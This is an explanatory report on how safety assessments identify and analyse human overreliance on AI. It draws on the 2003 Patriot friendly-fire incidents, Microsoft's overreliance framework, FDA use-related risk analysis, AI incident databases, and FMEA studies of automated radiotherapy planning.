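# Overreliance on AI in safety assessments: how the risk is identified and analysed, and where the methods fall short

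## What is overreliance, and why is it a safety hazard?

Overreliance on AI means relying on an AI system more than its performance warrants, for example by accepting a wrong output. Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem in pilots and control-room operators who worked with automated equipment. It now arises with narrow tools, such as software that reads medical scans, and with general-purpose assistants that draft legal briefs or write code. Organisations that use AI for serious work often have a person check its output for mistakes. A safety assessment (the structured process of working out how a system could cause harm and what to do about it) usually counts that person as a safeguard. If the person tends to go along with the AI, the safeguard is weaker than the assessment assumes.

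### The Patriot incidents of 2003

One of the best-documented cases comes from the invasion of Iraq and involves Patriot, a US Army air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them as aircraft, ballistic missiles or other threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

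On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The object was a British Tornado descending towards its base. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. An electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer by identifying itself, got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

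According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders then kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a person would get a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, the date FlightGlobal gives, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

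US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18%) shot down friendly aircraft. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked for a study of the human side, and John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on it. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it), Hawley (2007) blamed "unwarranted trust in automation" and the training behind it. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but operator training never included those warnings. Crews practised routines in a culture where they were expected to trust the system without question. Designers had left operators the tasks the software could not handle, and had paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. Hawley cautioned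 against blaming the crews too much, because in one sense they did what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley developed this explanation after the event, using inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training. He had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he was hardly neutral. But two separate inquiries support him on the central point. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software.

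Both inquiries also found other factors. The British board listed eight, including classification criteria that were far too broad, a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment that its crew did not know about, and communications gear still in transit from the United States, which left the battery with a poor picture of the airspace. The Defense Science Board put the poor performance of the identification system first. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), also cited a loss of skill after 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles. A more sceptical Patriot crew might have saved the Tornado, but they would still have had a wrong symbol,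 an aircraft that gave no identification, and one minute to decide.

### Overreliance, underreliance and their relatives

How much reliance is too much depends on where the system is used. Trust in Patriot's software served the coalition well against real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine that threatened defended areas, with eight confirmed successes against them and one probable success. But the coalition also flew some 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for every missile, and an operating mode meant for heavy missile attack was poorly suited to so many friendly aircraft.

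The opposite failure, underreliance, means rejecting or ignoring AI output that is correct and would have helped, and it can also kill. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with AEGIS, a similar US Navy system whose crews learn to put human judgement first. In 1988 the AEGIS ship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, so stress may explain the error as well as distrust of the equipment does. Patriot was also underused after the F/A-18 incident, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This ended the friendly-fire problem. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, but the batteries would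 have been largely useless against them because such missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission.

Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper supplied much of the field's vocabulary, called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". These terms still appear in the human-factors literature, but in writing on AI, "misuse" now mostly means deliberate harmful use.

Definitions of overreliance differ in a way that affects measurement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines it case by case, so a user over-relies whenever they accept incorrect advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also considers how much reliance the system's capabilities warrant. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 10,000 cases and each check takes an hour. Someone who never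 checks may be following a sensible policy, but they will accept the one wrong output, so they over-rely under the first definition and perhaps not under the second. To count harm, an analyst needs the case-by-case definition, because a wrong output harms the patient or pilot whether or not the reliance was reasonable. To choose a remedy, the analyst also has to ask whether the reliance was reasonable given what the person could see. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was missing communications gear, so telling them to be more careful would not have fixed the problem.

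Automation bias is the tendency to use automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Many authors, including Hawley and Kahn and colleagues, use the term for overreliance in general. The narrower sense distinguishes the tendency from overreliance, the behaviour it can cause. People also overrely for other reasons, such as having no time to do anything else.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. For example, Tesla's then president tested Autopilot in the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving the feature, in 2016, and wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable with it that he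 missed his exits while busy with calls and messages.

Overreliance produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong AI output. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado made this error. In a case Ibrahim and colleagues cite, so did lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases a language model had invented. An omission error is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. In the 2016 Tesla crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, did not intervene. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, explains that omission errors are easy to make because people treat the absence of a warning as information, when it may reflect only the limits of what the software can detect.

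### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a system is not enough to measure overreliance because "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior", as Lee and See write in their widely cited review, *Trust in automation*. Trust is a person's attitude that something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Their beliefs about the system influence this attitude, which in turn influences whether they intend to use the system. They can then act on that intention only as far as circumstances permit.

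How much people trust a system does not always determine how much they rely on it. An operator may trust an automated aid but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also change behaviour, even when trust stays the same. A clerk who thinks poorly of a system may still follow it all day because the queue is long and overruling it means filling in a form.

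A survey showing healthy scepticism among users is therefore weak evidence that they catch errors. Counting how often people follow the AI is not enough either. Raees and Papangelis point out that a user who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well without distinguishing good advice from bad. An assessment needs to measure what people do when the AI is wrong.

### Where the human check enters a safety assessment

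Safety assessments vary between industries, but most follow the same steps. Suppose a hospital radiologist sees an AI reading of each scan before signing the report.

1. **Find the hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Here, one hazard is a signed report that misses a tumour.
2. **Analyse the causes.** The AI may misread a faint lesion. The radiologist may see the AI's "clear" and look less closely, or may have 80 scans left and an hour to go.
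3. **Estimate the risk.** Analysts ask how often the hazard will arise and how bad the consequences will be.
4. **Choose controls.** These are measures that make the hazard rarer or less harmful, such as a better model, a second reader, or a rule that the radiologist looks at the scan before seeing the AI's reading.
5. **Check that the controls work.** Someone tests them before the system goes into use and keeps watching afterwards.

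Analysts usually add the human check at step 4, often as a single line such as "a radiologist reviews every AI reading." They then return to step 3 and lower their estimate of the risk, assuming that the reviewer will catch most errors. This is a problem when step 5 covers only the software, because the hospital may know its model's error rate precisely but have no figure for how often its radiologists notice the errors.

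Patriot had this gap. The US military required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody clearly defined the phrase. Hawley found that the requirement could mean little more than having a "warm body" at the console. The standby procedure before the F/A-18 incident was a similar human check that depended on one officer remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in.

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 Max, a civil aircraft, had the same weakness. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing's hazard classifications assumed that pilots would respond in a certain way if MCAS activated when it should not. Kahn and colleagues cite the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions on either flight, or on a third that narrowly avoided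 a crash. The overreliance was in Boeing's assessment, which depended on those assumptions, and not in the pilots' use of MCAS, which Boeing had barely explained to them.

Stein, writing about nuclear safety reviews, gives the question an assessor should ask: "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple relation turns that question into a number:

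undetected errors = cases × AI error rate × wrong-output acceptance rate

The last term is the share of wrong AI outputs that the person accepts. It covers both commission errors, such as a radiologist agreeing with an AI that marks a healthy scan as diseased, and omission errors, such as a radiologist signing off a diseased scan that the AI passed as clear.

Suppose the hospital reads 1,000 scans. The AI is wrong on 40 of them and the radiologist accepts 25% of the wrong readings, so 10 errors get through. The hospital then buys a better model, which is wrong on only 20 scans. The radiologist now meets an AI error once in 50 scans instead of once in 25, gets used to the readings being right, and checks less. If the radiologist then accepts 60% of the wrong readings, 12 errors get through.

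| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong AI readings | 40 | 20 |
| Share of wrong readings accepted | 25% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 12 |
| Agreement with the AI over all scans | 97% | 99.2% |

The model's error rate has halved but patients are slightly worse off, so improving model accuracy does not fix the risk on its own. This does not mean that better models are dangerous. If acceptance had stayed at 25%, only 5 errors would have got through, and the new model is safer than the old one as long as acceptance stays below 50%. The 60% figure is made up, and only experiments with real users can establish how far acceptance rises as errors become rarer.

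The bottom row of the table assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct reading. Agreement then rises from 97% to 99.2%, which a manager could easily take as good news about the new model. Correct readings so outnumber wrong ones that the overall agreement rate barely depends on how often the radiologist accepts wrong readings. Measuring how often that happens requires an independent way to identify the wrong readings, such as a biopsy or a panel of other radiologists.

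The relation also helps explain the Patriot case. The Defense Science Board estimated that 41,000 sorties and about 60 batteries created millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could be expected to produce a few wrong classifications. Training crews to trust the system pushed the last term towards one.

The formula leaves out severity and underreliance. It counts ten missed cysts the same as ten missed cancers, so a full risk estimate also has to account for how bad the errors are. It also omits the errors people make by rejecting correct readings. Suppose the hospital sternly warns its radiologists about the first model, and their acceptance of wrong readings drops from 25% to 10%, so 4 errors get through instead of 10. If the warning also leads them to overrule 1% of the 960 correct readings, and each scan is a plain yes or no, that adds nearly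 10 wrong reports. The total is then nearly 14, which is more than before the warning.

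## How do analysts find where overreliance could cause harm?

Before analysts can count the wrong outputs that users accept, they have to work out which ones to count. For the hospital's scan reader, that means finding out which errors radiologists might accept and which of those would hurt a patient. Analysts can ask the people building or buying the tool a set of standard questions, go through the radiologist's work task by task, and look up what has already gone wrong elsewhere. Surveys of experts can also suggest where to look first.

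### Microsoft's questions for product teams

Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025) wrote Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* for teams that build products with generative AI. It grew out of the company's own work on various products, according to *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025). The first half is about finding the risk, and the second half is about reducing it. To find the risk, a team works through three factors.

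| Risk factor | Questions for the team | Suggested ways to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes | What types of mistake can occur? How often? How hard are they for users to detect? | Systematic measurement, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), user feedback |
| Impact of overreliance | What happens when users accept the mistakes? How does this differ between use cases, and between low-stakes and high-stakes tasks? | Impact assessment |
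| User characteristics | How do the risk and its impact differ between groups of users? | Review of existing research, user surveys |

The hospital's AI can miss a tumour or mark a healthy scan as diseased. Microsoft's examples of mistakes also include a correct response that does not address what the user wanted, which an accuracy test could easily miss. For example, the AI might correctly report no tumour when the doctor ordered the scan to check for a broken rib. The team knows from testing that the first model is wrong on 40 scans in 1,000, so the team asks how hard those 40 errors are to spot. A radiologist can easily dismiss a mark over a normal rib, but a "clear" result on a scan with a faint lesion gives them no mark to check.

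Analysts consider how much harm an error could do and who is using the AI. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan, and a missed bleed in the emergency department can kill within hours. Microsoft lists four user characteristics that raise the risk of overreliance: low AI literacy, lack of expertise in the field, unfamiliarity with the task and high overall trust in AI. A trainee covering nights is therefore a bigger concern than a specialist who has read chest scans for 20 years.

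The team then writes down its judgement. In Microsoft's example, "product X" generates documents that may leave out information, which could lead people to make costly business decisions. Many of the users are new to their jobs and know little about AI, and Microsoft rates the risk as high. Microsoft also suggests imagining the news headline if users overrelied on the product, which for product X is "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data". The hospital's might be "Patients sent home with cancer after AI said clear". Writing a headline makes the team name a victim and a harm, but it works less well for harms that would never make the news, such as radiologists slowly losing the skill to read scans unaided.

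Microsoft gives no scale for the three factors, no rule for combining them and no threshold at which a risk becomes "high". This leaves a team with little guidance when some factors suggest a high risk and others a low one. Microsoft notes that users encounter frequent mistakes more often, but rare ones may be harder to detect. The hospital's better model makes half as many mistakes, but the radiologists may be less likely to catch each one. Two careful teams could weigh those effects differently and give the same product opposite ratings.

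Some of the suggested methods are also weak for this risk. User feedback will miss cases where a radiologist accepted a wrong reading, because the radiologist doesn't know there is anything to report. Surveys can identify which users are new to the job, but they are poor evidence of what people do when the AI is wrong. Microsoft brings in usability tests only in the second half, to check whether a remedy works. Vorvoreanu and colleagues call user research on remedies essential because remedies can backfire. For example, even an incorrect explanation can increase users' trust.

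Microsoft limits the framework to products whose output draws on a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results. Users of those products can, in principle, check an answer against the source. The scan reader strictly falls outside this limit because it classifies images rather than generating text from documents, but the questions still suit it well because the radiologist can check the scan. They suit a general chatbot less well when, for example, it advises someone to leave their job, because no source can settle whether the advice is wrong.

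### Use-related risk analysis

Microsoft's questions mostly concern a product or feature as a whole. Makers of medical devices look at individual tasks, using a method called use-related risk analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, lays the analysis out as a table with a row for each task. The analyst:

1. breaks the user's work into tasks;
2. asks how a user could do each task wrongly or fail to do it;
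3. works out what hazardous situation and what harm could follow;
4. rates the severity of the harm and marks the task as critical if the harm could be serious;
5. names a measure to control the risk, and a way to check that the measure works.

In step 4, analysts ask whether doing a task incorrectly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. This wording comes from the older FDA guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2016 FDA Guidance*. FDA revised that guidance in August 2026 but kept the focus on critical tasks, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. FDA's table has no column for how often an error occurs, which suits overreliance because the hospital doesn't yet know how often its radiologists accept wrong readings. Failure mode and effects analysis, covered in the next section, adds a score for frequency.

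An analysis of the scan reader might include these rows:

| Task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the patient's scan | Opens another patient's scan | The report describes the wrong person | Wrong or delayed treatment | Yes |
| Display the AI's marks | Leaves the marks switched off | The radiologist misses a lesion the AI found | Late diagnosis | Yes |
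| Choose the screen layout | Picks an awkward layout | Reading takes longer | Minor delay | No |
| Judge a "clear" that is wrong | Accepts it | The signed report misses a tumour | Late diagnosis | Yes |
| Judge a mark on healthy tissue | Accepts it | The signed report describes a disease the patient does not have | Needless biopsy | Yes |

The table captures overreliance only if the analyst includes a row in which the AI's output is wrong. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) is about making devices safe and effective for "the intended users, uses and use environments", so the natural starting point is the list of steps in the manual, and an analyst could easily stop after the first three rows. But a radiologist who accepts a wrong "clear" can follow all of the manual's steps correctly. They open the right scan, display the AI's reading and sign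 the report, with the same clicks as when the AI is right.

A list based on intended use also leaves out tasks that people invent. For example, a manual might tell radiologists to read each scan first and then compare their reading with the AI's. Towards the end of a long shift, some might instead use the AI to sort the queue and spend only a few seconds on each scan it marked "clear". They would then be relying on the AI for the first reading, a use its makers never analysed.

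To fill the first gap, the analyst can list every kind of output the tool produces and add a row for each way it can be wrong. To find the invented tasks, the analyst has to observe people at work or use evidence from tools already in use. FDA counts information about similar devices among the ways to identify critical tasks, according to a summary by RegDesk, a regulatory information company. Analysts can use these paper methods for situations too dangerous to act out in a test, according to the same summary.

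If a critical task is missing from the table, the maker may never test it. FDA finalised separate guidance in May 2026 on what makers should submit. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that the maker of a new device with no critical tasks can submit its reasons for finding none, without user test results. A maker that does find critical tasks considers the interface's history of use, its complexity, and whether existing risk controls are adequate before deciding whether to include test results. Lenz expects some disagreement between FDA and industry over these judgements. With the scan reader, a maker might assume that the radiologist's review is an adequate control, though a test should establish whether it is.

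Analysts could also miss overreliance that follows an update. When a maker modifies a device, it first asks whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling. If the maker switches to a more accurate model but keeps the same interface, it might answer no to all of these, even though radiologists may come to check the new model's readings less carefully.

### Incident records

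Analysts can use past incidents to identify possible errors that nobody on the team would have thought of. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, holds many examples. After reading about the lawyers who filed invented case citations, for instance, a hospital whose AI also drafts reports might ask whether a draft could refer to an earlier scan that never took place. One incident justifies adding a row to the analysis, however rare the problem may be.

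The database is much harder to use for estimating how common overreliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents to three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), with identical instructions to count cases where people trusted AI without adequate checking, but not cases where an AI system simply made an error or criminals used AI for scams. They classed an incident as overreliance only if all three models labelled it that way, which gave 147 incidents, or 11% of the total. The yearly number of these incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, but their share of all incidents stayed roughly level.

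To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models agreed on 78. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was a moderate 0.53. The researcher agreed with 70% of the models' overreliance labels, and the models found 70% of the incidents that the researcher considered overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is good enough to describe a trend, but they want more human coders and a larger sample before anyone draws stronger conclusions.

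The check has two further problems. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a sample of 50 incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance and 50 that they had not, but the published scores are only possible if the models had labelled 37. The sample also contains a far higher proportion of labelled incidents than the database does, which makes the models look better at finding overreliance than they are. The scores imply that the researcher saw overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had not labelled. If that rate held for all 1,192 unlabelled incidents in the database, the models would have missed about 208. Adding the roughly 103 incidents they labelled correctly gives about 310, more than twice the original count of 147. This estimate is rough, because it relies on one person's judgements and a sample that does not match its description, but it shows how uncertain the original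 count is.

Another set of labels points the other way. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the same database by type of risk. The AI Incident Database shows results for 988 incidents, of which 948 fall into five categories such as misinformation and malicious use. At most 40 (4%) are left for human-computer interaction, the category that contains overreliance. The totals suggest that each incident goes into just one category, so a court brief with invented citations may well count as misinformation. Nobody has systematically validated these labels either, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

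Ibrahim and colleagues found that overreliance's share of all incidents stayed level, but its share of incidents not caused by malicious actors could still have increased. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all reported incidents but 57% of those reported in 2025. If overreliance stayed at 11% of the total while malicious use grew from 35% to 57%, overreliance would have risen from 17% to 26% of the remaining incidents.

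A rising count of reported AI incidents does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous to rely on. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts mix how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on AI insurance, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It treats underreporting as probably the much larger effect.

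The gaps are also uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a single event to report. Overreliance in the hospital would be especially hard to detect. When the AI and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the scan looks clear until the patient falls ill, and even then journalists may never hear about it.

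According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the reports that do reach public databases mostly contain high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into broad categories but not to identify their precise causes. A short entry on the Tornado shootdown, for example, might mention only that the crew trusted a computer and leave out the other factors that the British inquiry found.

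Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question about who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which events count, and over what period. For the hospital, the question could be "How many of the AI's wrong scan readings do radiologists sign each year?" A news-based database cannot supply that number. At best it gives a minimum for the harm, and even that must be calculated carefully because one entry can cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries from 2025 about chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and those entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations.

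### What experts think of the risk

Experts can also judge risks that leave little trace in incident records. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. In late 2025, 272 AI experts compared 24 risks over the following five years. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 8th when they chose their top three concerns, but 20th for severity.

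The two rankings come from different groups. All the experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but they rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 111 claimed expertise in overreliance. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have seemed more striking, or that the severity scale did not fully capture what the experts cared about. The scale may suit sudden disasters better than many small losses. One participant mentioned lawyers who filed invented material in court, which could cost $10,000 in a single case. Another worried about a gradual loss of human judgement that institutions would find very hard to reverse.

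Although overreliance ranked 20th, the experts on average gave it, like each of the other 23 risks, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. These figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong records do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

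The definition was also much broader than accepting wrong outputs. It included emotional dependence on AI and criminals exploiting people's trust in it, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the concern was about cases like the radiologist's. But the experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance and unsafe use, with a median of 4 out of 5, and a hospital could reasonably take that as a reason to examine its scan reader closely.

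## How does failure mode and effects analysis treat overreliance?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from much the same table as use-related risk analysis, with a row for each way a task can go wrong. Analysts then score every row to decide which problems to tackle first. Manufacturers have long used FMEA, as have radiotherapy departments, where a planning mistake can send a damaging dose to the wrong part of the body. Radiotherapy planning is becoming heavily automated, so several published FMEAs deal with people who check AI's work.

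### From process steps to a score

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) recommends FMEA for radiotherapy. In the procedure described in AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide*, a team drawn from the different professions in the department:

1. maps the process step by step;
2. lists each step's failure modes, which are simply the ways it can go wrong;
3. looks for the causes of each failure mode;
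4. works out the effect on the patient;
5. gives each cause three scores from 1 to 10, for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection;
6. multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number, which can run from 1 to 1,000.

The team then works on the rows with the highest numbers and scores them again once it has made changes.

On the AAPM's scale, an occurrence score of 1 means that the failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means more than 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. Higher detection scores mean that more failures go unnoticed, from at most 0.01% at a score of 1 to more than 20% at a score of 10.

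When the failure is a wrong AI output, the occurrence score represents the AI's error rate and the detection score represents the wrong-output acceptance rate, both used earlier to count undetected errors. An analyst's assumptions about overreliance therefore mostly affect the detection score. FMEA also scores severity, which the earlier count left out.

### A worked example from medical imaging

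Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, worked through a simplified example. A hospital scans a cancer patient, an AI system looks for lesions, and physicians interpret its output and decide on treatment. These are some of the rows:

| Failure mode | Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
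|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI prediction | Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty AI prediction | Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Faulty interpretation by physicians | Human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty interpretation by physicians | Faulty AI output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Wrong treatment decision | Insufficient decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |

Overreliance belongs in the fourth row, where physicians misinterpret a case because the AI was wrong. Its detection score of 2 implies that someone will almost always notice in time. Yet the model's wrong predictions, in the first row, score 10 for detection because physicians might never notice a tumour that the AI missed. Mercolli and colleagues don't explain the 2. The occurrence scores are also hard to reconcile. The fourth row scores 6 and no cause of a faulty prediction scores above 3, but physicians can't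 be misled by faulty output more often than the AI produces it.

Suppose the physicians tend to rely on the AI, and the analyst raises the detection score from 2 to 8. The risk priority number becomes 6 × 10 × 8 = 480, which moves the row from a three-way tie for second place to first, with twice the score of the next row. Even an 8 may be too low. The hospital radiologist in the earlier example accepted 25% of wrong readings, which is above the 20% threshold for a score of 10. A detection score of 10 would raise the risk priority number to 600.

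The scale stops at 10, so the 60% acceptance rate with the hospital's better model also scores 10. Because that model is wrong less often, its occurrence score will be the same or lower, and so will its risk priority number, even though more errors get through.

Mercolli and colleagues combine the FMEA with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harm back to the failures behind it. In their tree, faulty AI output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to recognise the error, which engineers call an "and" gate. A hospital can therefore compensate for an unreliable model by strengthening the review, for example with training, a second signature and enough time to read each scan, and can then lower the detection score. This is sensible as long as the review works, though the review protects less if seeing the AI's answer makes physicians more likely to miss the error.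 In the example, however, the review gets a good score before the hospital has strengthened it.

The scores are illustrative values for a generic hospital, not measurements. Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that reliable data are often missing, which makes the scoring subjective and the risk priority number uncertain.

### The Radiation Planning Assistant

Researchers have carried out FMEAs of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed mainly for clinics with few specialists. Staff upload a CT scan, and a radiation oncologist approves the prescription. The software then draws outlines, called contours, around the organs and the areas to treat, and plans the radiation beams. Staff are supposed to review the plan before treatment.

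Kisling, Johnson and colleagues published the first of these analyses, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, in 2019. They identified 68 failure modes with 113 causes in automated treatment planning for cervical cancer, then rescored them to account for a set of automatic checks and guided manual ones. The highest risk priority number fell from 504 to 315. The risk that the physician approves the plan without reviewing it comprehensively stayed at 300. They rated this unlikely (3), but potentially catastrophic (10) and very hard to detect (10). As other risks fell, it rose from fourth place to second.

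The team could base many occurrence scores for software failures on tests with about 500 CT scans. They had no such data on how often physicians skimp on a review, so they had to estimate it. They also warned that automation could lead to overreliance and less careful reviews.

A larger team later spent twenty 90-minute meetings on the tool and found 290 failure modes, 126 of which arose only when staff used it (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021, *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*). The team decided to act on the 21 failure modes with a risk priority number above 125. Automation bias or operator error caused most of the high-risk failure modes. The developers removed unnecessary data entry and changed the training to stress review of the output, and the highest number then fell from 486 to 288. Nealon and colleagues concluded that FMEA is an effective way to reduce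 risk. But the team got the lower numbers by rescoring the list, not by counting errors, so the fall mainly reflects how well they expected their changes to work.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four language models to look for failures that the earlier teams had missed. The models produced 190 suggestions. The researchers removed 67 duplicates and 44 suggestions that were irrelevant or not meaningful, which left 79 new failure modes, and experts scored these by consensus. Only three exceeded 125, and all three concerned unclear roles and accountability:

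| Failure mode | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff bypass a quality check | 5 | 8 | 9 | 360 |
| Staff silently leave responsibility to others | 4 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Nobody has the job of validating contours | 4 | 6 | 8 | 192 |

In the first row, users assume that an automated system has already done all the necessary checks. Nair and colleagues attribute this to unclear roles, and distinguish it from an older row in which users trusted the plan too much and skipped the review. The difference is small, because wrongly assuming that the software has checked its own work is also overreliance. But the choice of cause affects the remedy, since a clinic may retrain everyone if it blames excessive trust, or assign the check to a specific person if it blames unclear roles.

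Two groups of users in South Africa reviewed the results. They said their clinics guard against the three failures by having physicists check the plans and oncologists do a final review. But both groups agreed that staff could become complacent if they believed the tool had checked everything and nobody was clearly responsible.

*Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, by De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues, reports a similar view of a more ambitious system. Eight European centres scored the risks of a hypothetical workflow in which people review the result only at the end. Their scores differed so much that the researchers rescaled each centre's scores against its own maximum. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, manual review had the highest average risk, at 0.46, followed by automatic contouring at 0.44. The software that coordinates the steps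 scored 0.07. Even after rescaling, the centres varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.17 for manual review.

All four radiotherapy analyses put the human check among the main risks, but their findings are not fully independent. The three analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant came from the same cancer centre, and De Kerf and colleagues drew on Nealon's list for their scoring template. De Kerf and colleagues also left automated checks out of their hypothetical workflow, so the final review was the only safeguard, which may have raised its risk score.

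### Problems with the risk priority number

Mercolli and colleagues question whether it is meaningful to multiply the three scores. The scores are ordinal, so they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. The occurrence and detection scales do refer to percentages, but their steps are so uneven that multiplying the scores gives a different answer from multiplying the percentages.

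Two equally severe failures can get the same risk priority number even when one reaches patients four times as often as the other. Suppose, using the percentages at the ends of the scale, that the first failure occurs in 5% of a million treatment plans, or 50,000, and reviewers miss 0.01% of them, so 5 reach patients. The second occurs in 0.01% of the plans, or 100, and reviewers miss 20% of them, so 20 reach patients. The first failure scores 10 for occurrence and 1 for detection, and the second scores 1 and 10, so their risk priority numbers are equal. If reviewers relied heavily on the tool and missed 60% of the second failure, 60 would reach patients, and its risk priority number would still be the same.

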